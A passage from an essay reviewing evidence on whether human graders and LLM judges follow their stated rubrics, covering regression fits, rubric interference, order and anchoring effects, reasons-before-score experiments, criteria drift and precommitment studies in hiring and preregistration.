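| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
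| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges fail to implement their rubrics. This is surprising in one respect, because the judge writes its criterion ratings and its verdict in a single output. The ratings are already in its context when it gives the verdict, so it could anchor on them.

However, some of the gap may come from the prompt, which instructs judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the particular task before giving the verdict. A judge that complied would use different weights for different questions. For example, a judge might go only by correctness on half the questions and only by style on the other half. If the two scores were uncorrelated and equally spread, a single regression over all the questions would explain only 50 percent of the variance in its verdicts, even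 though the judge followed its criteria every time.

This excuse is less convincing given the study's other main finding, that the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues take this as a sign that judges barely distinguish the criteria. If correctness and style scores correlate at 0.93, the imaginary judge's changes of weight hardly matter, and the same regression explains more than 96 percent of the variation in its verdicts. This argument holds only if the correlations are between individual scores. Averages over many questions usually correlate more strongly, so changing weights could still matter if the 0.93 describes models' average scores.

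The 0.93 also need not be entirely illusory halo, because better models may give answers that are both more correct and more complete. The rubric also includes remarks that short answers typically score higher on correctness and on conciseness, which gives judges a reason to raise or lower those two scores together.

Some of the unexplained variance comes from how the researchers' software recorded ratings. When it could not extract a rating from a judge's output, it entered a tie. This happened to about 8 to 17 percent of DeepSeek's criterion ratings in the first three of the study's settings, and to 33 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety ratings in one setting. False ties weaken the fit, but DeepSeek's seem far too rare to explain why its criterion ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variance in its verdicts.

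Randomness may account for more of the unexplained variance in the better-fitting judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 13.6 percent of LLM judges' outcomes flipped on average when the same evaluation ran again at temperature 1, a setting that lets a model vary its output. For a judge that chooses equally often between two answers, that rate would mean about 27 percent of the variance in its verdicts is random. This is close to GPT-4o-mini's unexplained share, so noise could account for much of a gap that size. However, Feuer's judges may have been more consistent, and random variation in a criterion rating can carry over into the verdict without worsening the fit.

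*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reuses Feuer's measure and treats the unexplained variance as implicit bias from factors outside the rubric. This interpretation seems too strong, since changing weights, missing ratings and chance can all produce unexplained variance. A judge with a strong halo effect could also have a high R² and look nearly unbiased.

The gap almost disappears when the benchmark turns individual verdicts into a ranking of models. Criterion scores then explain 99.8 percent of the variation in overall scores. Feuer and colleagues think the conversion hides real uncertainty. Averaging over hundreds of questions can remove random error, but not a preference that affects every comparison. The ranking's near-perfect fit is therefore poor evidence that individual verdicts followed the rubric.

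### Judging criteria together or separately

When Feuer and colleagues had judges rate criteria one at a time instead of all in one output, the models' scores changed a lot but their ranking stayed mostly the same.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests individual verdicts for rubric interference, which occurs when a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria are in the prompt. The main test compares the judge's verdict on a criterion presented alone with its verdict on the same criterion in a full list. Other tests vary the size of the list, change its order or add criteria from unrelated conversations.

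On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89 percent of criteria, but all of its verdicts matched for only 36 percent of conversations. The second figure is much lower mainly because a single changed verdict prevents a full match. With ten criteria and an independent 11 percent chance of a change on each, only about 30 percent of conversations would match fully. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B matched on 73 percent of criteria and fully on 8 percent of conversations. Interference also appeared in FLASK, a dataset with only three criteria per answer, where Qwen3-32B gave the same score both ways 70 percent of the time.

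Randomness between runs cannot explain these changes, because repeated evaluations agreed at least 98 percent of the time. But a judge can give the same borderline verdict every time it sees an identical prompt and still change it after a small edit of any kind. Some of the apparent influence of the other criteria may therefore be a general sensitivity to edits.

Judging from the full list may also sometimes produce the better verdict. If one criterion asks for advice to see a doctor and another for signs of an emergency, seeing both could help a judge understand what each is meant to cover. The paper uses the separate verdicts as its standard because they are stable, but stable verdicts can still be wrong. Training judges to reproduce their separate verdicts when working from a list raised full matches for Qwen3-8B from 22 to 59 percent on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions. After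 the same training, the rate for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench was 36 percent.

The choice of method may matter less for comparing judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used both methods to run three LLM judges on 5,003 pairings of a work and a criterion, each with human labels. It compared them with decision models, cheaper systems that return probabilities for the permitted answers without writing reasons. Its main conclusions were the same with either method, including that a decision model can often replace an LLM judge. Interference could still be present, because individual verdicts can change in both directions without much effect on average accuracy.

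Scoring each criterion separately also did not bring the judges close to human standards. On a set of essays by English learners, one of the decision models and the three LLM judges agreed with each other at an average of 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the human labels averaged only 0.18, while the human raters reached 0.50. The LLM judges saw one criterion at a time, so interference between criteria in a prompt cannot be the cause. The study suggests that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. The human raters also worked from the benchmark's original instructions, whereas the judges read a new version of the rubric.

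### Different reasons for the same verdict

Another statistical approach compares the reasons two evaluators give when their verdicts agree. DeLucia and colleagues found that when judges and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, their reasons overlapped partly in 45.2 percent of cases and were entirely different in 30.2 percent. When both called an answer complete, their reasons fully matched about half the time.

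The method was fairly generous to the judges, since a judge got full credit for mentioning everything the clinician had mentioned, no matter how many other faults it listed. Another LLM, GPT-5 Mini, did the matching, guided by a small set of hand-labeled examples, so the exact percentages depend on how accurately it matched different descriptions of the same concern.

DeLucia and colleagues also varied the rubric, comparing a simple three-point scale for missing content with a five-point scale that described its levels by potential harm. On HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini caught 68 percent of incomplete answers with the more detailed scale, up from 39 percent with the simpler one. But the probability that it would score a random complete answer above a random incomplete one rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

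In this case the rubric influenced the verdicts mostly by making the judge stricter. The detailed scale hardly changed which answers the judge considered better. Llama 3.3-70B was a partial exception, whose figure rose from 0.53 to 0.65 on the same data. On the study's other dataset, where clinicians had directly recorded the omissions in each answer, the model's figure was 0.50 under both scales.

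### Whether models can report their own weights

Despite these results, there is good evidence that an LLM's account of its own standards has some value. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences and tested whether the models could report them. The researchers invented 100 characters who each made one type of choice, such as between two condos that differed in five attributes. Each attribute had a random weight from -100 to 100, so a character could prefer low ceilings and dislike natural light. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights.

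The models then made new choices, from which the weights behind them were inferred by regression. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could not have worked out their answers by looking back at their choices, which were in other conversations. Common sense would not have helped much either, since the original models, without the new preferences, reported weights that correlated with the inferred ones at only 0.10 and -0.01.

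Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result for people on a similar task is about 0.80, from work by Morris and colleagues in 2025. It remains unclear whether the models introspect, since learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught them to describe themselves that way.

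These results make it harder to dismiss a judge's stated weights as pure rationalization. But a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variance in the reported weights unexplained, and choosing between condos is simpler than grading an essay. An LLM judge with a rubric can also repeat the weights in its prompt, whether or not it used them, while Plunkett's models had no such weights to repeat.

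## Experiments in which people commit to criteria before seeing the case

People cannot tailor their criteria to a case they have not seen, so an experimenter can have one group state its criteria before seeing the case and compare its verdicts with those of a group that did not. If people already apply stable criteria evenhandedly, they should reach the same verdicts either way. If they normally fit their criteria to a verdict they favor, those who commit first must either give up that verdict or reach it another way, such as by adjusting the scores for each criterion.

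### Hiring a police chief

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, studied hiring for stereotypically male jobs. In Experiment 1, 73 students evaluated applicants for police chief and rated the importance of various credentials. They gave more importance to whichever credentials the male applicant had, but did not do the same for the female applicant. For example, how important they rated toughness relative to communication skills could depend on which of the two the man had.

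An applicant's gender did not affect how the students saw the applicant's traits. This suggests that the students changed the standard, rather than that stereotypes made them read the same application differently. People who shifted their criteria in the man's favor also considered themselves more objective, so asking them whether they had been fair would not have revealed the shift.

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports similar behavior in six studies of hiring and college admissions decisions. The studies covered gender and racial bias, including favoritism toward people's own group and toward other groups. Participants justified biased choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Norton and colleagues argue that this lets people act on a bias while appearing unbiased to others and to themselves.

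None of this establishes that the shifting criteria affected the choice, because people could have chosen the man first and adjusted the criteria afterward. Uhlmann and Cohen's Experiment 3 addressed this with 117 people, half of whom rated the criteria before reading about the applicant. The men's average ratings of the applicants were:

| | Male applicant | Female applicant | Gap in the man's favor |
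|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
| With commitment | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

The gap closed, which is hard to explain if the criteria were purely an afterthought. But this does not show that the men applied the criteria they had stated. Perhaps they still began with a preference for the male applicant and dropped it because they could no longer find a respectable reason for it. That would fit Norton's account, in which having a justification permits the bias. The criteria would then constrain the verdict by limiting which verdicts people could defend, even if nobody used the criteria to arrive at a rating. Rating criteria first may instead have made the men more careful, in which case rating the criteria for a different job might have worked as well.

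An experimenter could check whether each man's rating followed his own commitments. If it did, men who had committed to toughness should prefer a tough applicant of either gender, and men who had committed to communication skills should prefer a good communicator. Randomly assigning the commitments would be better, because a man's stated criteria may reflect other things about him.

The statistical evidence is also thin. The interaction, which tests whether the effect of the applicant's gender depended on commitment, had a p-value of .04, just under the conventional .05 threshold. If men and women took part in equal numbers, each average in the table comes from only about 15 men. The true effect could easily be much smaller than the one in the table.

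### A replication that found the opposite bias

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reran parts of this research in a much larger study, *Creative destruction in science* (2020). They combined materials from Experiment 1 with materials from a 2007 study, also by Uhlmann and Cohen, in which making people feel objective had led them to rely more on sexist beliefs.

The original effects did not replicate, and some reversed. Male evaluators now slightly favored the female candidates, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Making men feel objective increased their ratings of women. Of 194 other researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against women, and the average forecast was a bias of 0.36 standard deviations in men's favor.

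Candidate gender also had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. But among people who considered themselves highly objective, the criteria shifted in favor of women, the opposite direction from the 2005 finding. People may therefore still adjust criteria to suit whichever candidate they favor. With 24 effects tested, though, a pattern found in only some participants deserves caution.

It is hard to tell whether the original effects were false positives or whether people had changed in the 15 years between the studies. Tierney and colleagues found some support for two explanations of the reversal. Participants who strongly rejected sexist beliefs tended to favor women. Participants who had taken part in similar studies also tended to favor women, possibly because they guessed the purpose and did not want to look sexist. Either tendency could also affect a commitment experiment, since asking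 people to state their criteria before they see a candidate may make them suspect a test of fairness.

Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the commitment manipulation, so their results don't directly contradict Experiment 3. But they found no gap in men's favor in their replication, which removes much of the support for Experiment 3, because that experiment is about commitment closing such a gap.

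### Choosing a research method before learning the results

Better evidence for commitment comes from *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), which tested whether commitment reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it agrees with what one already believes. In Study 6, participants read about research on whether home care or day care is better for children. Some of the studies assigned children to home care or day care at random, and the rest used statistical matching, which compares children who are similar in other respects. One group of participants said which method they considered more valid before learning what the studies had found.

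Participants who had not committed to criteria beforehand rejected the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs. For example, a woman who believes in home care and learns that a randomized study favors day care can decide that randomization is a poor way to study families. This is much harder if she has just called randomization the better method. Among participants who had committed, beliefs no longer predicted how they evaluated the studies, and the evidence changed their beliefs more.

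The sample was large and Ebersole had registered the prediction in advance, but the criterion was unusually simple. A participant who has chosen random assignment as the criterion can't easily claim that a randomized study fails to meet it. A grader who has committed to "a clear argument" has far more freedom, since almost any essay is clear in some ways and unclear in others. The result may not carry over to the vaguer criteria in many rubrics.

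Commitment also acted on a different bias from the one that Uhlmann and Cohen proposed. They thought that people wanted to hire the man and changed the criteria to allow it. In an earlier experiment on child care, Uhlmann and two other researchers had likewise found that desires outweighed beliefs. Participants who believed that home care was better but expected to use day care favored studies that supported day care. When Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Study 6, they found that such people instead favored studies that fitted their beliefs. Actual parents, who had more at stake, were no more biased than people who only expected to have children. Since there was no wishful thinking in the data, Study 6 can't show whether commitment would reduce it.

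Judging a study partly by its result can be reasonable. If ten good studies favor home care and an eleventh favors day care, a sensible reader will look harder for a flaw in the eleventh. Tierney and colleagues mention that such effects may be compatible with rational updating. Committing to criteria beforehand could then make people more consistent but also prevent them from using what they know. Whether it improves their judgment depends on how good their earlier beliefs were, which the experiment did not measure.

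### Preregistration

Scientists commit to criteria for their own work through preregistration, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. They do this partly to prevent "HARKing", or hypothesizing after the results are known. Tierney and colleagues also describe researchers who measure an outcome in several ways and publish only the version with the largest effect. In both cases, the researcher picks the standard of success after learning which one the data meet.

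Two of Ebersole's other experiments illustrate why it matters when people record a prediction. Participants reported how well they expected to do on a difficult anagram task, some before the task and others after finishing it. Those who predicted beforehand were further from their actual performance and revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Predictions given afterward were closer, probably because people already knew how the task had gone, so there was less of a surprise to learn from. Criteria that a grader writes after reading an essay may be unreliable for the same reason, even if the grader sincerely believes they were the criteria all along.

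A registered plan doesn't force anyone to follow it, but it lets readers see which analyses were chosen in advance. In the forecasting exercise by Tierney and colleagues, the main preregistered test showed that researchers' individual forecasts were positively related to the actual effects. A second preregistered test averaged the forecasts for each effect, and the relationship was still positive but not statistically significant. The figure of 184 out of 194 came from an unregistered follow-up analysis. Without the plan, readers could not have told which of these was meant to be the main result.

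An analysis plan written by a team that includes someone familiar with the data is a weaker commitment than one written before the data exist. Tierney and colleagues registered their reanalysis of Study 6 only after data collection was over, and one of them, Ebersole, had already analyzed the data for his dissertation. They disclosed this and called the reanalysis a secondary analysis.

### Stated weights and repeated ratings

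Experiment 3 left open whether people use the criteria they commit to. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) provide some evidence in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Before each round, participants said how important they considered eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. They then scored each idea on each quality and gave it an overall rating. One idea, written by a human, appeared in both rounds, and participants did not know in advance that it would return.

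Zhang and colleagues multiplied each participant's scores for this idea by that participant's stated weights. The totals strongly predicted the overall ratings. The researchers take this as a sign that the stated standards tracked the judgments.

But this would probably have happened even if the participants had ignored their weights. Suppose someone gives originality a weight of 0.8 and clarity 0.2, then scores three ideas 9, 6 and 3 on originality and 8, 5 and 3 on clarity. The weighted totals are 8.8, 5.8 and 3.0. With the weights reversed, they are 8.2, 5.2 and 3.0. Both sets of weights would predict the overall ratings about equally well, because the two scores rise and fall together. A more informative test would compare how well each person's ratings are predicted by their own weights and by equal weights or a colleague's, preferably using ideas that are strong on one quality and weak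 on another.

The repeated idea also shows a limit of committing to weights. The relative importance of the qualities, which Zhang and colleagues inferred by regression, stayed stable between rounds, but the ratings did not. Overall ratings of that idea had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their rating exactly. On the scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before a researcher could be confident that the change was more than noise. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.60 for originality and 0.28 for clarity, where 0 is chance.

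The average rating rose by only 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, although the title calls the change drift. Most of the change came from individuals shifting their ratings in different directions. Fixed weights cannot prevent this, because a person can keep the same priorities and still score an idea's clarity differently on another day.

### Criteria that come from seeing cases

People may also change their criteria because they have learned something, so a change may be less suspicious than the discussion so far implies. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Who Validates the Validators?*, their study of EvalGen, the tool whose users changed their criteria as they graded. They watched nine professionals who build products with LLMs use the tool. Most of the nine worked on a prompt that asked an LLM to pick out the names of people, companies and other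 entities in 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, often from a list that another LLM suggested, and marked outputs as good or bad.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, but the tool only let them do so by finishing and starting over. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the LLM sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and wondered whether a name taken from a hashtag should count. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

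Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. The hashtag example supports their conclusion well, because someone who has never seen the problem would have little reason to write a rule about it, and a reasonable person might need a moment to decide what the rule should be.

The change from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realized that a few stray words do no harm. Or they may have lowered the standard to one the LLM could meet, which would be closer to what Uhlmann and Cohen's students did for the male applicant. The study had no independent measure of which outputs were good enough, so there is no way to tell which happened. The participants may also have revised more readily because they started from an LLM's list and had not worked out those criteria themselves.

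One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad. The earlier grades constrained these verdicts but made them a less accurate record of what the participant thought.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) looked for criteria drift among people who knew the subject better. Five dietitians, five math teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services wrote criteria for LLM answers to three requests in their field, first from the request alone and again after reading three answers.

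The experts could specify a lot in advance. One dietitian wanted a recommended cereal to have less than 20 percent of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10 percent for fiber and for protein. But the experts added more criteria once they saw the answers. The dietitians wrote nothing at first about whether an answer was easy to understand, then wrote an average of 4.2 such criteria after reading some. When an answer recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, she added a rule against those diets by name.

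Some of the new criteria seem to have come from the answers themselves. One answer opened by saying that a product was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then wrote that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. That may be good advice, but the answer that inspired it would naturally meet it. The criteria from experts, lay users and LLMs became more alike in this phase, as all three groups wrote criteria around features they had just seen. Szymanski and colleagues say this may be overfitting, meaning that the criteria suit these answers better than they would suit others. The same problem could affect AI judges that write criteria after seeing the answer.

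The design probably exaggerates drift somewhat. The researchers asked everyone to refine their criteria or add more, and no group reconsidered its criteria without reading the answers. A dietitian who thought about the request for another 15 minutes might have remembered readability without seeing any answers. The participants also never gave overall verdicts, so it is unclear how often the new criteria would have changed one.

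### Committing after seeing other cases

Graders can commit to criteria and still allow for some drift. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants committed before reading about a particular applicant, but the experiment doesn't show that people must write criteria before seeing any applicants. A grader can read 20 essays, revise the rubric as needed, and then mark the rest without changing it. One of Shankar's participants similarly suggested that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The hashtag problem would then probably come up early, and the grader could no longer tailor the rubric to the essay being marked.

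Grading some outputs before choosing criteria won't settle the criteria completely. Two of Shankar's participants graded between five and ten outputs first, and one of them still revised the criteria later. When an unforeseen problem comes up, the grader can change the rubric openly and apply the new version to everything, including the work already marked. This takes more work than making an exception for one essay, but it removes most of the opportunity for favoritism, since the new rule has to apply to essays the grader liked less.

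Fixed criteria can also become outdated if the people who wrote them change their standards. Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM evaluator to the first round of ratings and had it choose each researcher's six best AI-generated ideas, out of 100, for the second round. The apparent improvement from its choices disappeared when they adjusted for how each researcher's rating had changed on the one idea they rated in both rounds. That adjustment is unreliable because it uses a single idea per person, and ratings of that idea were noisy. Graders who want to know whether their standards have changed would need to mark a fair number of old cases again.

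## Experiments that change the order of criteria, reasons and score

A rubric can list its criteria in any order, and a grader can give reasons before or after the score, without changing what the criteria require. Researchers have varied the order of the criteria to test whether graders treat a criterion the same way wherever it appears. They have also moved the reasons before or after the score to test whether writing them affects the score.

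### Human raters and a mirrored rubric

Ballard (2017), in *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, trained 31 university students with no grading experience to score essays by learners of English. The standard rubric listed content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) from left to right, each worth 20 points. A mirrored rubric had the same text with the categories in the opposite order. One group scored 20 essays with the standard rubric and rescored them five weeks later with the mirrored one. The other group started with the mirrored rubric. An eye tracker recorded which parts of the rubric the raters looked at.

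Position clearly affected where they looked. Raters worked from left to right under both rubrics, and mechanics got much less attention when it came last. The averages of the two groups were:

| | When listed first | When listed last |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds until raters looked at content | 109 | 187 |
| Seconds until raters looked at mechanics | 125 | 188 |
| Seconds per essay spent on content | 7.3 | 6.6 |
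| Seconds per essay spent on mechanics | 6.6 | 4.0 |

When mechanics came last, one group scored it without looking at its description for an average of 3.6 of the 20 essays, compared with 2.1 when it came first. However, that group's change in viewing time for mechanics was the only statistically significant change in viewing time.

The evidence about memory is weaker. Five weeks after their first training, raters who had seen content first recalled 33 percent of its descriptions, while those who had seen it last recalled 15 percent. Ballard attributes the difference partly to position. But the first group also recalled more of the descriptions for mechanics, 55 percent compared with 38, even though it had seen mechanics last. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was almost as large as the difference for content, so the first group may simply have had better memories.

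The importance ratings have a similar problem. At the same point, raters who had seen mechanics last rated its importance at 6.9 out of 10, and those who had seen it first rated it at 7.7, but the two groups' ratings were already 6.5 and 7.5 before any training. After training, both groups considered organization the most important category, wherever it appeared.

The order of the categories had little effect on the scores. The two groups used opposite orders in each round, and Ballard found no significant difference in how severely they scored any category. Over both rounds, raters were slightly harsher in every category with the standard rubric, and the average total was about 59 out of 100 with that rubric and 60 with the mirrored one. Ballard describes a halo effect in a summary of the project, in which the first category affected how severely raters scored the rest. This could explain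 the lower totals, because raters were hardest on content and organization, which come first in the standard rubric. But the gap is small, and it could also have arisen if the group that began with the standard rubric happened to become more lenient over the five weeks.

Raters typically first looked at the rubric almost two minutes after it appeared on screen, probably because they were reading the essay. They may have formed an impression of the essay before consulting any category, in which case the order of the categories would matter less.

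### The order of criteria for LLM judges

LLM judges seem more sensitive to the order of criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, rotating only the order of the criteria. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. On a five-point scale, the gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. These gaps somewhat overstate the effect, since chance alone would make some positions score higher than others. The prompt told the judges not to explain their scores, so the results may not hold for judges that write reasons.

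Order can matter because an LLM generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it. When an LLM judge scores several criteria in one output, later scores can therefore depend on earlier ones. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries on coherence and then on consistency with the article. The two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

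Stureborg and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, where an earlier number pulls later judgments toward it. But a halo effect from an overall impression could also produce matching scores. The researchers tested the effect of order more directly by moving coherence from first to fourth place in GPT-3.5 Turbo's output. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' fell from 0.400 to 0.368. Earlier scores may therefore have made later ones slightly less accurate.

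Researchers can also test for anchoring by planting an earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a "prior score" picked at random from 0 to just under 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with this information than without it. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before answering. With one model on one scoring task, the researchers also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and warning the judge to disregard the information, but neither reduced the effect on scores. The warning did improve accuracy in a separate experiment that used industry data and asked for categories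 instead of scores.

The judges may have responded mostly to being told that an earlier attempt had scored poorly, rather than to the number itself. The prompt also gave an attempt number, and in the cases that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined most closely, how low the prior score was made little difference. This response is somewhat reasonable, because the prompt didn't reveal that the score was random. The experiment shows that a score already in the text can affect a later one, but it is weaker evidence that a judge's own score for coherence affects its score for consistency.

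### The order of the score levels

A rubric also lists the score descriptions within each criterion in order, usually from 1 to 5. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that reversing or shuffling these descriptions changed 19 to 46 percent of scores, depending on the judge and the dataset, though most of the changes were small.

Much of this may come from a general sensitivity to how the prompt looks, since replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with Roman numerals changed 16 to 52 percent of scores. The changes also did little harm to accuracy. Reversing the levels changed 46 percent of Qwen3-8B's scores on one dataset, but the rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522.

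Judges also differ in which positions they favor. Xu and colleagues rotated the levels so that each score appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20 percent of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31 percent of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28 percent of the time. Averaging a judge's scores over several random orders reduces this bias. Among the judges whose agreement with human raters improved, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. Ballard similarly suggests having human raters score the categories in random order.

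These biases can affect which answer wins. When Xu and colleagues compared averages over ten rotated orders with averages over ten runs in the standard order, the top-ranked answer differed for 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Some of these differences may be broken ties rather than reversals. A judge that sees the same order every time will tend to give an answer the same whole-number score on each run, so two answers can easily tie.

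### Reasons before or after the score

In the experiments with score levels, the prompt told the judges to write feedback before giving each score. The order of the levels affected their scores anyway, so writing reasons first does not stop irrelevant features of the prompt from influencing the verdict. Writing reasons first could still help a judge apply the criteria.

Suppose x is the prompt, including the work and the rubric, r is the reasons and s is the score. If a judge gives its reasons first, it generates r from x and then s from x and r, so the probability of a particular output is P(r | x) × P(s | x, r). If it gives the score first, it generates s from x and then r from x and s, so the probability is P(s | x) × P(r | x, s). In the second case, the written reasons cannot affect the score because they don't exist yet, but the score could still depend on some of the same internal processing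 that later produces them.

A judge may give the same scores whether it writes its reasons before or after scoring. For example, a judge might rate the problems in a dialogue from 1 to 10, where 10 means severe. When it writes reasons first, it describes serious problems in half of its runs and gives an 8, and describes minor problems in the other half and gives a 4. When it scores first, it could also give an 8 half the time and a 4 half the time, then write reasons to match, so the finished outputs would be the same. But if it always gave a 4 when it scored first, writing the reasons beforehand must have made a difference.

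Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, found a difference like this in an early version of GPT-4. They used the same 10-point scale and 25 sets of AI-generated dialogues, all of which had problems such as repetition or contradictions. The average score was 5.34 with reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. Without any reasons, the average was 3.13, so asking for reasons after the score barely changed it. A newer version of GPT-4 showed almost no difference, averaging 7.54 with reasons first and 7.69 with the score first.

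In this study, giving reasons first may have helped the early model follow its instructions. The prompt told judges to consider the number of problems more than their impact, and problems are easier to count once they are listed. In a smaller test with one set of dialogues, Chen, Chu and Nakayama removed this rule and four others. Most scores fell, and the differences between output formats shrank. But listing problems could also make a judge harsher for reasons unrelated to the rules. The researchers did not compare the scores with human ratings, so it is unclear whether 5.34 or 3.26 was more accurate.

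Reasoning models make this experiment harder to interpret because they write long reasoning before the answer that the user sees. Even when the answer gives the score before the stated reasons, the model has already reasoned in writing. An experimenter would have to control that earlier reasoning as well.

Xu and colleagues varied how much two reasoning models deliberated and measured their bias toward score levels in particular positions. When GPT-OSS-20B scored stories, the test statistic for bias fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. Anything above 9.5 is statistically significant, so more deliberation reduced the bias but did not remove it.

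### Better results from scoring first

Scoring first has worked better than explaining first in at least one essay-marking system. Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, trained a small language model to score essays on qualities such as content and organization and to explain each score. Its agreement with human scores averaged 0.711 when it scored first and 0.682 when it explained first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 also rated the explanations higher when the score came first. Do and colleagues argue that a score gives the explanation something definite to justify, whereas explanations written first vary more in quality.

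The training data may have favored this order. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote the training explanations from prompts that included the human graders' scores, so the explanations justified a verdict already given. A model that learns to explain first is therefore trained on explanations that reliably point to the right score. With a new essay, it has to write its own explanation without being given the score, and any mistakes can carry over into the score it produces.

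Steadier explanations are also not necessarily more faithful to what produced the score. Suppose a model scores essays only by length, then explains every low score by saying that the essay lacks evidence. Its explanations would consistently match its scores. They might even be true, since short essays often contain less evidence, but they would still be rationalizations. An experimenter could detect this by removing evidence from an essay while keeping its length the same, then checking whether the score falls. Do and colleagues measured how good the explanations were, which doesn't settle whether they were faithful.

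However, learning to write explanations did improve the scores. The same small model's agreement was only 0.664 when it learned to give scores without explanations. An explanation written after a score cannot have affected that score, so the benefit must have come from changes to the model during training.

### The limits of evidence from order

If a judge gives different scores when it writes reasons first, writing the reasons affected the score, but the effect may have little to do with the criteria. A list of complaints could lower an essay's score through its negative tone, whether or not the complaints concern anything in the rubric. To separate the effect of tone from that of the criteria, an experimenter could give the judge prewritten reasons that all have the same tone and vary whether they mention problems that the rubric counts.

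The reasons could also reflect a verdict that the judge has already formed, just as criteria written after reading the work can. A judge inclined to fail an essay may write complaints and then a low score. The score would depend on the complaints, which would themselves result from that inclination. Making the judge commit to its evidence before scoring would not fully solve this, because it could select evidence that suits the verdict.

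Finding no order effect is also ambiguous. The newer version of GPT-4 gave nearly the same scores in both orders. It may have computed a score before writing anything and then generated reasons to fit. Or it may have detected the same problems in the dialogues either way and applied the rules without needing to write the problems down first.

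## Experiments that rewrite the rules and leave the case unchanged

Changing the order of a rubric leaves its requirements alone, so it cannot show whether those requirements shape the verdict. A counterfactual rubric edit, which changes the requirements and holds the work fixed, can show this if the experimenter compares the resulting change in verdict with the change that the edit requires:

| Edit | Example | Required change |
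|---|---|---|
| Reverse a criterion | "Advises seeing a doctor" becomes "does not advise seeing a doctor" | "Met" becomes "not met", or the other way around |
| Remove a criterion | Delete the only criterion that an essay failed | Fail becomes pass |
| Reweight the criteria | Swap the weights of argument and style | Depends on the essay's score for each |
| Renumber the scale | 1 means excellent instead of 5 | The number changes, but the level of quality it stands for does not |

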